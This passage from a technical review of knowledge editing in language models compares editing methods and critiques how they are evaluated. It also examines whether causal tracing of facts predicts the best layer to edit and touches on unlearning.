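| An edit succeeds if | the new answer is more probable than the old one | the model writes the new answer |
| AlphaEdit in Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0% | 32.2% |
| AlphaEdit in LLaMA-3-8B | 99.8% | 94.3% |

Scoring, the most obvious difference, can't explain the whole gap. AlphaEdit still reached 94.3% in LLaMA when the model had to write its answers. In Qwen, general capability also fell from 58.5% to 17.5%, so the edits had badly damaged the model.

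A rough calculation shows how much the scoring could matter. Suppose the damaged Qwen model had learned 32% of the new answers and otherwise favored the new or old answer at random. A test that only compares those two answers would score it at 32% plus half of the remaining 68%, or 66%. That would still leave 34 points unexplained.

The ridge weight is unlikely to explain the different rankings. In the FisherEdit paper, values from 0.001 to 1 all gave at least 99.3% edit success in Qwen, though the test covered only ten updates to the weights.

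The number of updates may explain the difference better. An editor needs 30 updates to make 3,000 edits in batches of 100, but 3,000 updates to make them one at a time. In the *BetaEdit* tests, AlphaEdit broke a related model, Qwen3-4B, within 5,000 single edits. Without the batch size from the LocFT-BF paper, nobody can check this explanation.

The choice of layers could also be responsible, since AlphaEdit's original experiments didn't include Qwen. The LocFT-BF paper has evidence that this choice matters a lot for some editors. On Qwen2.5-14B, UltraEdit reached 12.5% edit success when it used the same layer numbers as on the 7B model, and 34.2% when it used layers at the same relative depth. LocFT-BF scored about 99% with both choices.

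In LLaMA, MEMIT scored 71.9% in the LocFT-BF paper and 48.0% in the FisherEdit paper, even though the LocFT-BF paper used a harder test with three times as many edits. Batch size probably explains the higher score. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that MEMIT works best when it receives all the edits in a single batch, so tuning the batch size helps it.

### Three ways to score one answer

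Suppose an edit is meant to change a model's answer about who designed the Space Needle from John Graham to an invented architect, Jean Paul Martin. For simplicity, each word counts as one token. The table shows what the edited model predicts as the tester supplies more of the new answer.

| Text supplied after the question | Next word of the new answer | Its probability | Model's top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
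| Nothing | Jean | 0.50 | Jean |
| Jean | Paul | 0.20 | Pierre |
| Jean Paul | Martin | 0.60 | Martin |

A probability comparison checks only whether the new answer is more likely than the old one. The FisherEdit paper does this with the average loss per token,

$$\ell(a\mid q)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(a_t\mid q,a_{<t}),$$

where $q$ is the prompt, $a_t$ is token number $t$ of the answer, $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $T$ is the length of the answer. The loss for "Jean Paul Martin" is 0.94. If the model gives "John" a probability of 0.05 and "Graham" after it 0.30, the loss for the old answer is 2.10. The new answer has the lower loss, so the edit scores 100%.

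Token accuracy is the share of positions where the model's top choice matches the new answer. Testers normally measure it with teacher forcing, supplying the correct earlier tokens at every step. Here the model gets "Jean" and "Martin" right but predicts "Pierre" instead of "Paul", so the edit scores 67%. The mistake doesn't affect the last word, because the tester replaces "Pierre" with "Paul" before asking for it.

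In free generation, the model continues from its own words. It writes "Jean", then "Pierre". If it then writes "Dupont", it has named the wrong person, and the edit scores zero.

Specificity scores vary for similar reasons. The FisherEdit paper reports 73.3% specificity for AlphaEdit on CounterFact in LLaMA-3-8B, requiring only that the old answer remain more likely than the new one for neighbouring subjects. *KLOD* reports 15.8%, but requires the edited model's prediction to match the original model's. *KLOD* also made about three times as many edits, so the scoring may not explain the whole difference.

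### Scores that a broken model can get

In Suresh and Hariharan's rerun of AlphaEdit, collapsed models still scored about 50%, the score expected by chance when a test only compares two answers. LLaMA3-8B scored 49.0% after 5,000 edits, so it may have retained none of them rather than half.

CounterFact measures specificity with prompts about neighbours, which are subjects that share the edited fact's old answer. If the model treats the edited subject and its neighbours alike, any rise in edit success lowers specificity by the same amount, and the two scores add up to about 100. Perfect edits would bring the sum to 200. The sum was 97 for the unedited LLaMA3-8B and 99 after 5,000 edits.

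In the FisherEdit paper's LLaMA results, AlphaEdit's two scores add up to 173. The sums for the other eleven competing editors are all between 99 and 107, which means their edits hardly distinguished the chosen subjects from their neighbours. This is hard to see from the paper's averages of edit success, generalization and specificity, which range from 42% to 55% for these editors and make them look mediocre rather than useless.

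At least two of the eleven, RLEdit and UltraEdit, can do better. They scored 24.2% and 52.4% in that test, but 65.3% and 68.3% in the LocFT-BF paper, where LLaMA had to write the answers after 3,000 edits. Their low scores probably come from how they were set up for that test, so the scores are weak evidence of how FisherEdit compares with a well-configured competitor.

Token accuracy has a different baseline. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, LLaMA3-8B had 37.0% edit success on ZsRE before any editing. Partial credit and answers the model already knew probably explain much of this.

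### What happens when the model writes its own answers

The *Mirage* paper measured how much these choices had inflated earlier results. Its dataset, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets. One example is "To whom was Grete Stern married?" (Horacio Coppola). The researchers used only questions that the unedited model got wrong, so the edits correct real mistakes and the score before editing is zero.

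The WILD evaluation method ("without intervention, live decoding") puts a short instruction before the question and lets the model write until it stops. GPT-4o-mini then judges the answer.

Each edit targeted one fact in a fresh copy of Llama-2-7B. Six editors averaged 96.8% edit success under the usual scoring and 38.5% under WILD. WISE and GRACE ranked ahead of ROME and MEMIT under the usual scoring but came last under WILD, with 21.6% and 1.2% respectively.

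Average scores also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so QAEdit was not the main reason for the drop.

Further tests on 3,000 QAEdit questions in LLaMA-3-8B separate the causes. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above, and the scores are edit success in percent.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
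| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge instead of token accuracy | 75.1 | 78.9 | 70.7 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| No cut-off at the right answer's length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe flaw because it reveals both the content and the length of the right answer. In the table, length appears to matter more. For FT-M, ROME and MEMIT, hiding the correct tokens lowered scores by 8 to 14 points, and removing the length cut-off lowered them by another 18 to 23.

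Without a cut-off, edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and another wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". These answers are useless in practice, but they don't show that the edit failed to store the fact. Training the model to stop, as the LocFT-BF paper did with its end markers, may fix many of them.

The same experiments help explain GRACE's conflicting results. When GRACE received the exact edited question, it produced the right answer 99.2% of the time, as long as the test cut off the output at the right length. Adding "Please answer the question" before the question reduced accuracy to 0.3%. The stored value works, but the added words probably move the hidden state outside the edit's radius.

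WILD still uses only questions whose correct answer is the new object. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) changes the questions, and reports that adding a simple negation made all nine editors it tested fail completely on all four datasets. Asking whether a statement of the new fact was true or false also lowered every editor's score considerably. These tests expose that an editor can do well on ordinary questions by making the model produce the new answer whenever the subject appears.

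### How a comparison can favour one editor

Fine-tuning has often performed poorly in comparisons because researchers ran it badly. In the *Mirage* paper, FT-M trained on 1,000 QAEdit facts one after another and reached 22.9% edit success in LLaMA-3-8B. The same research group later trained on all the edits together with LocFT-BF, which reached 96.3% on 1,000 QAEdit facts, though in a different model, Qwen1.5-MoE. Yet the FisherEdit paper, from October 2026, still uses the 2020 method of Zhu and colleagues as its fine-tuning baseline and leaves out LocFT-BF.

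Unequal tuning can also favour fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues tried 160 combinations of layer and module in LLaMA to choose where LocFT-BF should train, using ZsRE, one of the datasets in the final comparison. They tuned the competing editors' batch sizes but otherwise kept the official settings. Unequal tuning alone can't explain a lead as large as LocFT-BF's, but the competitors might have done better with a similar search.

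Many comparisons leave out retrieval editors. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) and *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) exclude them because they don't change the model's weights. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) counts any method that changes the model's behaviour as model editing.

The narrower definition makes sense in a study of weight changes. But someone who only wants up-to-date answers from a model also needs to know whether retrieval would work better. The *Mirage* paper also leaves out in-context editors, and acknowledges they may do better at answering questions.

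A test with too few edits can miss an editor's limits. AlphaEdit's original tests stopped at 3,000 edits, before the decline that Suresh and Hariharan found. The FisherEdit paper tested ten updates, too few to show whether FisherEdit would still work after thousands. Testing each editor until it fails would be more informative, especially if the tests also varied the batch size, as *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* does.

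### Comparing the families

No single study covers every kind of editor, so the table combines three tests. A dash means that the test in that row didn't include the editor or that its score wasn't reported.

- Edit success, generalization, general capability and time per edit come from the LocFT-BF paper, after 3,000 ZsRE edits in LLaMA-3-8B.
- The ripple-effect scores come from Cohen and colleagues' test of randomly chosen facts in LLaMA-7B.
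- The time per answer comes from Jung and colleagues' test of LightEdit.

| | Locate-then-edit | AlphaEdit | Constrained fine-tuning | External memory | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success (%) | 26.2 (MEMIT) | 64.5 | 99.0 (LocFT-BF) | 4.2 (WISE) | – |
| Generalization (%) | 23.3 (MEMIT) | 40.6 | 75.8 (LocFT-BF) | 3.5 (WISE) | – |
| Ripple effects (%) | 48.7 (ROME) | – | – | – | 82.5 |
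| General capability, 57.3% before editing | 25.7 (MEMIT) | 54.7 | 57.0 (LocFT-BF) | – | – |
| Seconds per edit | 9.9 (MEMIT) | 12.3 | 0.27 (LocFT-BF) | 14.4 (WISE) | – |
| Seconds per answer | – | 0.184 | – | 0.202 (LightEdit) | – |

WISE does not represent all memory editors well. LightEdit reached 95.4% edit success on ZsRE in Jung and colleagues' tests, but that was after 1,000 edits and in a different setup, so the figure isn't directly comparable with LocFT-BF's. The most useful missing test would compare LocFT-BF with a good retrieval editor on ripple effects, using the same edits and free generation.

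The FisherEdit paper tested AlphaEdit on RippleEdits but did not test a prompting method. In Olmo-3, AlphaEdit had 96.7% edit success but only 33.4% specificity, compared with 76.1% and 63.8% for fine-tuning. RippleEdits tests whether other facts about the edited subject stay the same, so AlphaEdit seems to disturb these much more than it disturbs facts about neighbouring subjects.

The measured time per edit depends on whether researchers count preparation. In the FisherEdit paper, AlphaEdit took about 2 seconds per edit after almost 11 hours of preparation. Spread over 975 edits, the preparation adds 40 seconds per edit, but over 100,000 edits it would add only 0.4 seconds.

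Weight editors add no computation once the edit is complete, because the model stays the same size. Retrieval editors add a search to every question, and some add other steps. The editor in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), for example, also has the model write out its reasoning before it answers.

LightEdit adds 0.018 seconds to each answer. That delay would add up to the ten hours AlphaEdit needed for 3,000 edits after about two million answers, but it would reach LocFT-BF's 13 minutes after only about 45,000. These are rough estimates because the timings come from different machines, but they suggest that retrieval takes less total time than fine-tuning only when the model answers few questions.

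## Does tracing a fact tell an editor which layer to change?

Any method that changes a model's weights requires a choice of layer, and a poor one can sharply reduce edit success, as it did for UltraEdit in Qwen2.5-14B. Locate-then-edit methods base this choice on causal tracing, which measures how much of a lost answer returns when an experimenter restores one internal state. Traces averaged over many facts point to a region where edits usually work, but the trace of a single fact is almost no help in choosing the layer for that fact. Researchers who try many layers often find better ones than tracing suggests.

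### A test on 652 facts

Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that each case had a fact to locate in the model. They traced every fact, then used ROME to replace its answer with a false one at nine different layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28.

They measured edit success as a share of the possible improvement,

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}},$$

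where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 2% to 51% scores 0.5. The tracing effect uses a similar scale: if restoring the MLP outputs around some layer recovers half of the probability that the noise removed, the effect there is 0.5. Hase and colleagues restored five neighbouring layers at a time and took the largest effect over all tokens.

In GPT-J, the correlation between the strength of a fact's trace at layer 6, ROME's default, and the success of edits there was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If a fact were easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should have worked better where traces were stronger.

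In a regression, the layer ROME edited alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because most of the variation between layers probably comes from failures at layer 28, the last one tested. ROME scored above 96% at every other tested layer. The paper's error figures imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32, close to the 0.31 that would result if one layer scored zero and the other eight scored 0.98. Since nearly all edits at the other layers succeed, there is very little variation left for tracing results to predict.

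ROME's generalization scores varied much more, but tracing predicted them only slightly better. The layer explained 27.9% of their variance, and tracing added 2.4 points. For specificity, the layer explained 1.1% and tracing added 0.5 points. The high success rate therefore accounts for the 94.7%, but not for how little tracing adds.

Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they repeated the analysis in GPT-2 XL, on ZsRE, and with a different way of locating facts, which sets internal states to zero and measures how much the answer's probability falls. They also considered whether most facts are spread across so many layers that an edit to any layer will hit part of them. If so, tracing should work better for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. It added 0.2 points for those facts.

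### Editing problems that resemble tracing

Writing a new fact may simply have little to do with finding an old one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems, some of them much closer to what tracing measures. One of their prompts is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The standard edit makes the model answer "Sweden" instead of "Spain". The other problems were:

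- Tracing reversal makes the model give whatever answer it gave when noise hid the subject.
- Fact erasure makes "Spain" less likely, without specifying a new answer.
- Fact amplification makes "Spain" more likely than it already is.
- Fact forcing adds noise to the subject, as tracing does, and makes the model answer "Spain" anyway.

The experiments used ROME, MEMIT and the constrained fine-tuning of Zhu and colleagues. The fine-tuning was run once on a single layer and once on five neighbouring layers. MEMIT also edited five layers, so both five-layer methods could change exactly the layers that the trace had restored.

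Each cell shows the percentage of variance in edit success that the layer explains, followed by the points that tracing adds.

| Problem | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard edit | 75.6 + 0.2 | 77.5 + 0.2 | 94.7 + 0.1 | 67.7 + 0.1 |
| Tracing reversal | 6.7 + 0.0 | 75.1 + 0.1 | 29.4 + 1.5 | 21.2 + 0.6 |
| Fact erasure | 64.3 + 0.3 | 69.8 + 0.2 | 85.7 + 0.0 | 92.5 + 0.0 |
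| Fact amplification | 38.3 + 1.0 | 42.4 + 1.1 | 88.0 + 0.0 | 90.5 + 0.1 |
| Fact forcing | 69.7 + 2.7 | 63.4 + 3.2 | 42.2 + 0.3 | 34.5 + 0.9 |

Tracing added at most 0.3 points for erasure. This is perhaps the most surprising result, since deleting a fact seems to be the task that would benefit most from knowing where the fact is.

Only fact forcing with fine-tuning showed a noticeable link between tracing results and editing success. Hase and colleagues attribute this link to the noisy input, because the other editing problems varied the target answer and the direction of the change but showed no similar link. Even so, an editor would get better results by ignoring the traces and always editing an early or middle layer. Fact forcing also has little practical use, because it trains a model to recognise a subject through artificial noise.

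The fine-tuning rows show that, in the standard edit, tracing was nearly as useless for constrained fine-tuning as for ROME and MEMIT. Constrained fine-tuning doesn't write through a subject key as those two methods do, so the key alone probably doesn't explain their insensitivity to where a fact is.

### Averages and individual facts

These results are compatible with the success of ROME and MEMIT, which take their layers from averaged traces. An average can identify a good layer even when the individual traces are misleading. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Each cell gives the tracing effect, then the edit success, both in percent.

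| Fact | Layer 5 | Layer 15 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | 70 / 60 | 60 / 95 | 10 / 50 |
| Gazi University | 20 / 80 | 50 / 95 | 60 / 30 |
| Eiffel Tower | 30 / 70 | 70 / 80 | 20 / 40 |
| Average | 40 / 70 | 60 / 90 | 30 / 40 |

The average tracing effect peaks at layer 15, where edits also succeed most often, at 90%. All three layers rank in the same order by average tracing effect and by average edit success.

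Editing each fact at the layer where its own trace peaks gives a much worse result. The Space Needle's trace peaks at layer 5, Gazi University's at layer 25 and the Eiffel Tower's at layer 15. Edits at those layers succeed 60%, 30% and 80% of the time, or 57% on average. Within each layer, the fact with the strongest trace is the hardest to edit. Layer 15 works well for all three facts, although only the Eiffel Tower's trace peaks there.

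The failure of individual traces undermines the usual explanation of why ROME and MEMIT work, which is that the edit overwrites a fact where the model stores it. Many GPT-J facts have traces that peak at layers 16 to 20. Facts with weak traces at layer 6 were no harder to change there, although the explanation implies that they should be. This doesn't show that ROME and MEMIT edit the wrong layers, because they use the average trace.

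Agreement between averages is also fairly weak evidence. Each model has only one averaged curve for tracing and one for editing, and any two curves that are high in the early and middle layers and low at the end will agree quite well.

### Why edits work in so many layers

Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information about a subject accumulates gradually in the hidden state, so an edit in one layer may add enough to override what five or ten earlier or later layers contribute.

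They also point out a difficulty with it that they leave unresolved. Rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that later layers depend on receiving the right information at the right point. That makes it odd that an edit can insert a new fact at so many different depths and still work.

In their broader interpretation, tracing shows which internal states carry information about a fact while the model processes a prompt, but an editor needs to know where changing the weights would have the desired effect. The two places may be the same, but they don't have to be. For the same reason, a successful edit at some layer is poor evidence that the layer held the original fact.

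The study tested only short English prompts about simple relations between a subject and an object, on models with at most 6 billion weights. Its methods locate facts by layer, and other approaches, such as looking for individual units, might do better. Hase and colleagues think research into how models work will probably improve editing eventually.

### A sweep of 160 locations

A more direct way to choose a layer is to fine-tune each one and compare the results, as Yang and colleagues did while developing LocFT-BF. Earlier fine-tuning editors had mostly reused the layers used by locate-then-edit methods, without testing whether those layers suited gradient training.

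For each layer, Yang and colleagues separately trained the whole layer, the attention block, the whole MLP, the MLP's output matrix, and the up-projection matrix before it. With five options in each of LLaMA3-8B's 32 layers, there were 160 locations to test. They made the same 1,000 ZsRE edits at each location, then measured edit success, generalization, and general capability on school mathematics, exam questions and translation. They ran similar sweeps in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

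Nearly all edits succeeded at almost every location. Training a whole layer, attention block or MLP sometimes worked less well at particular depths, but training the output matrix worked reliably at every depth. Yang and colleagues conclude that the capacity to learn new facts is spread widely over the network. This fits Hase and colleagues' hypothesis, but it is little evidence of where the old facts were stored, because gradient training could teach a layer a new answer even if that layer didn't help produce the old one.

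Location mattered much more for the other two measures, generalization and general capability. Generalization was highest in the early layers, around 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. General capability also had an early and a late peak, but the late one was stronger. Training larger parts improved generalization, while training single matrices better preserved general capability.

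No single location is therefore best, and the choice depends on what the operator values. Yang and colleagues prioritized general capability, partly because extra training examples can improve generalization afterwards. This is why LocFT-BF trains layer 22 in LLaMA, far from layers 4 to 8, which the FisherEdit paper used for locate-then-edit methods. It also trains a late layer in Mistral. In Qwen, it trains layer 6, which is inside the traditional range, though later layers also worked well.

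Layer 22 is near the smaller generalization peak, which may be one reason LocFT-BF generalized poorly on CounterFact in LLaMA. It can't be the main reason in general, because LocFT-BF generalized even worse in Qwen, where it edited an early layer.

Hase and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a different measure. They had the unedited GPT-J continue phrases such as "Space Needle is a", then measured how much less predictable those texts were to the edited model. A large change suggests that the edit altered the model's basic representation of the subject. Editing late layers did best on this measure, although editing early and middle layers did better on most others. Including this measure in the overall score narrowed the differences between layers and moved the best results slightly towards the middle.

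### Golden layers

Tracing isn't a good way to choose which layer to edit for each fact, but a method that was would be valuable if the best layer varies a lot between facts. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) measured how much choosing a layer for each fact could improve editing. They edited each fact at every layer with R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, and recorded the best result. They then compared the average of these best results with the results from the single layer that worked best for the whole dataset. They call a fixed layer "golden" if it does about as well as choosing a layer for each fact.

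The table shows edit success in percent, with the best layer for each fact before the slash and the best fixed layer after it.

| Dataset | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA2-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 100.0 / 99.9 | 96.9 / 96.7 | 100.0 / 97.6 |
| CounterFact | 100.0 / 98.7 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| WikiRecent | 99.7 / 98.9 | 99.0 / 97.9 | 99.9 / 97.9 |
| WikiBio | 89.0 / 82.6 | 100.0 / 99.1 | 93.0 / 85.4 |

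In most cases, choosing the best layer gained almost nothing. The gaps were larger on WikiBio, which has longer target texts, but even these overstate what a practical method could achieve, because the first figure in each pair comes from trying every layer and keeping the best result. However, the scoring used teacher forcing, and a stricter test might show larger differences between layers.

In GPT-2 XL, the best fixed layer was between 15 and 19 on all five datasets that Datta and colleagues used, close to ROME's layer 18. They conclude that the best fixed layer depends much more on the model than on the data. The results are less consistent in the other models, where the best layer ranged from 4 to 19 in LLaMA2 and from 13 to 35 in Gemma3. But many layers in those models had nearly equal scores, so picking a different one made little difference. A layer chosen using a tenth of the data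 usually did almost as well as the best layer on the other nine tenths.

The best layer also depends on the measure. In GPT-2 XL, specificity was highest at the last layer on every dataset, possibly only because edits there have little effect on anything, as ROME's failure at the last layer of GPT-J suggests.

### Finding a golden layer with gradients

Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues propose a shortcut called Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA). For each fact $i$ in a small sample, it computes two gradients for the weights of layer $L$: $g_{i,L}$ for the loss on the old answer, and $g'_{i,L}$ for the loss on the new one. It then selects the layer with the largest total overlap between them,

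$$L^*=\arg\max_L \sum_i g_{i,L}^T\,g'_{i,L},$$

after excluding layers with outlying scores.

Their justification is that a high score guarantees a small edit. To a first approximation, the smallest weight change that lowers the loss on the new answer by $\delta$ has length $\delta/\|g'\|$. The overlap can't exceed $\|g\|\,\|g'\|$, so a large overlap means that $\|g'\|$ can't be very small, which limits the length of this smallest change.

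The argument doesn't really explain why the old answer's gradient should help. Suppose one layer has gradients (3, 0) for the old answer and (2, 1) for the new one, and a second layer has (0, 3) and (3, 0). The overlaps are 6 and 0, so LGA selects the first layer. But the second layer needs the smaller change, because the new answer's gradient is longer there. A rule based on the argument alone would ignore the old answer. However, Datta and colleagues found that using only the new answer's gradient worked worse, so the old answer's gradient seems to add something the argument doesn't account for.

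In GPT-2 XL, editing the layers chosen by LGA gave overall scores 1.9% higher on average than editing those chosen by causal tracing. On ZsRE, LGA's scores were 8.7% higher than those from random layers, averaged across the three models. Tracing also beat random layers, so averaged traces contain useful information about where to edit.

Tracing and LGA can still fall well short of the best fixed layer. On WikiBio, choosing the layer by tracing gave 68.9% edit success in GPT-2 XL and 68.2% in Gemma3, 14 and 17 points below that layer. LGA reached 74.8% in GPT-2 XL, about 8 points below.

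Causal tracing can also be slow. It was sometimes no faster than editing at every layer and comparing the results, in which case an operator might as well do that and get a direct answer. LGA was about 30 to 60 times faster than this exhaustive search.

### Tracing and editing in diffusion models

Most of this evidence comes from models that generate text from left to right. Masked diffusion models start with a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) adapted causal tracing and MEMIT to these models to test whether facts and edits end up in the same places.

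In Park and Jo's two main models, LLaDA and Dream, traces again peaked in the early and middle MLPs at the last subject token, though less sharply than in comparable left-to-right models. Park and Jo then edited a window of four layers, moving it through each network and measuring edit success at every position. They compared the traces with edit success using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the layers in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

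The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, the traces weakened after the middle layers, but edits still worked well in much later ones. Inaccurate traces are unlikely to explain this mismatch, because two other ways of locating facts, one based on gradients and one on switching off MLPs, agreed closely with tracing in both models.

LLaDA's correlation of 0.98 is the best result for tracing in any of these studies, but it compares averages. The traces and the edits used different sets of facts, so the comparison can't show whether a fact's own trace predicts where to edit it. Neighbouring windows also share three of their four layers, which smooths both curves and makes a high correlation more likely.

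Park and Jo chose their layers by testing every window rather than relying on tracing. They took the window with the best combination of edit success and generalization. For LLaMA-3-8B, this was layers 1 to 4, whereas the LocFT-BF sweep led to layer 22 in the same model. The two studies used different editors and valued different outcomes, but the model's original facts were in the same place both times, so the location of those facts can't explain both choices.

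The best token to edit was more consistent. In LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA, edits succeeded 95% of the time at the last subject token, 68% at the first subject token and 41% just after the subject. The trace was still only a rough guide to the best token. In the small model DiffuGPT-m, the trace peaked at the first subject token, where edits succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last.

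### Choosing a layer for each edit

Two 2026 editing methods select layers separately for each edit, and their papers report gains from this, though neither method uses causal tracing to select them. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSE, which multiplies an MLP's output matrix by an orthogonal matrix. This rotates or reflects the outputs without changing their length, so the overall size of the weights stays constant however many edits accumulate.

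MOSE looks for a layer where the edit needs a small change relative to the size of the weights multiplied by the strength of the layer's response to the prompt. Suppose layer 10 needs a change of 4, has weights of size 2 and responds with strength 5, which gives 4/(2 × 5) = 0.4. Layer 20 needs a change of only 3 and also has weights of size 2, but it responds with strength 2, which gives 3/(2 × 2) = 0.75. MOSE would choose layer 10, then also edit the layers on either side of it.

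Xu and colleagues made 5,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B in batches of ten. Editing ROME's usual layer gave the worst results, the selected layer did better, and the selected layer with its two neighbours did best. They take this as evidence that different facts are located in different layers.

The test can't establish that, because the fixed layer was ROME's default rather than the best one from a sweep. Some of the gain may come from using better layers on average. Spreading thousands of edits over several matrices should also reduce interference between the edits, wherever the original facts are stored. A fairer comparison would include the best fixed layer and a randomly chosen layer for each batch.

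Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, choose layers for each input in models that process images and text. Causal tracing took about nine and a half minutes per input in these models, so they replaced it with a measure that needs only one run. It converts the hidden state before and after each MLP into word probabilities and records how much the MLP raises the probability of the desired answer $y$:

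$$c_\ell=\log P_{\text{after}}^{\ell}(y)-\log P_{\text{before}}^{\ell}(y).$$

An MLP that raises the probability of the new answer, $y$, from 1% to 4% scores 1.39, and one that raises it from 10% to 20% scores 0.69. The editor, LDKE, changes the highest-scoring layers in the second half of the network. The score identifies layers that already push the model towards the new answer, and doesn't measure where the old fact is stored.

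The table compares three ways of choosing layers, with scores in percent. Related questions have answers that follow from the edit, and unrelated questions ask about other things in the same image.

| Layers | Edit success | Rephrased questions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three | 94.8 | 93.1 | 70.9 | 19.8 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 95.2 | 93.3 | 75.0 | 17.4 |
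| Chosen for each input | 96.0 | 91.1 | 76.3 | 19.7 |

Most of the improvement on related questions came from replacing the last three layers with the traced ones, which is evidence for tracing. Choosing layers for each input added only 1.2 points, and the score on rephrased questions fell by 2.2. Without repeated runs, differences this small could be due to chance. It is also unclear which model the figures describe, because the paper names Gemma3 but the first row is identical to its results for InternVL3.5.

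These figures come from single edits. After only ten edits in a row, LDKE's edit success fell almost to zero. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to the network that computes LDKE's weight changes, which they trained on the original model and which stops working as the weights move away from their original values.

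## What can locating a fact still offer?

Fine-tuning, external memories and prompts can all change a model's answers without tracing a fact, so tracing is unnecessary when the only goal is a new answer. These results don't show that locating facts has no use. There is less evidence about removing the old fact or making an edit hold up in unusual prompts, and some of it suggests that the choice of layers matters.

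### The argument from competitiveness

The case against localization can be written in four steps:

1. If a model stores a fact in the layers that tracing picks out, editors that write to those layers should change the fact better than other editors do.
2. Other editors do just as well.
3. So the model doesn't store the fact in those layers.
4. So locating facts is useless.

Step 2 is roughly true for edit success, but not all of the other editors work without a chosen location, as SERAC and in-context editing do. AlphaEdit takes its layers and subject keys from MEMIT, so its success isn't evidence against choosing a location. LocFT-BF trains a location chosen by trial, and Yang and colleagues left multi-layer and whole-network training out of their sweep because it performed poorly and disrupted general capability. Their results are evidence against using tracing to choose a location, but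 not against choosing a location at all.

Step 1 is the weakest. Suppose a model answers with the city that has the highest total score, and each layer can add points to any city. Only layer 5 stores the location of the Space Needle, by adding 5 points to Seattle. One editor changes layer 5 to add those points to Paris instead. A second editor leaves layer 5 alone and trains layer 20 to add 8 points to Paris. Both models now answer "Paris", so both editors have perfect edit success, even though only layer 5 originally stored the fact.

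Step 3 therefore doesn't follow. Equal performance doesn't support the storage claim either, which is hard to test directly because nobody has an independent record of where ordinary training put a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that checking one locating method against another would be circular, since it would show only whether the two agree. Hase and colleagues' finding that a fact's trace doesn't predict edit success also leaves the storage claim open.

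Step 4 leaves out a difference between the two edited models. Layer 5 still adds 5 points to Seattle in the second model, but not in the first. If an unusual prompt or further training cuts layer 20's contribution from 8 points to 3, the second model goes back to "Seattle".

### Overriding a fact and removing it

A prompt or an external memory can override a fact, but it can't remove the fact from the model's weights. That matters little when a company wants its chatbot to name the new prime minister instead of the old one, but a great deal when the fact is someone's phone number. Unlearning methods try to remove such information from a trained model.

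Tests of unlearning can miss this difference. In December 2025, *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* applied ROME, IKE and WISE to TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors. The researchers tried to make a Llama-2-7B model trained on all the authors forget a tenth of the material, then compared the result with a model never trained on that tenth.

The main measure, forget quality, comes from a statistical test that compares the probabilities two models assign to the right answer relative to wrong ones. A value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the models. Model utility combines scores on the material the model should keep.

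| Method | New answer used for the edit | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | – | 1 | 0.614 |
| IKE | A wrong answer | 0.249 | 0.473 |
| ROME | The word "dummy" | 0.121 | 0.153 |
| WISE | A wrong answer | 0.0000009 | 0.603 |
| Gradient difference | – | Almost 0 | 0.589 |

IKE passed the test without removing anything. According to the paper, this limits IKE's use when someone can access the model's internal knowledge. ROME also passed, but it badly damaged the model. WISE's software didn't apply the edits when the model generated text, so its result is weak evidence about side memories.

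Gradient difference, an ordinary unlearning method, trains the model away from the forgotten answers and towards the retained ones. Its answers had almost no overlap with the forgotten text, but it failed the test because it had made the right answers less likely, relative to wrong ones, than they were in the model that had never seen them. Forget quality therefore measures how closely a model's answers resemble those of a model that never saw the forgotten text, and can't show whether the information is gone.

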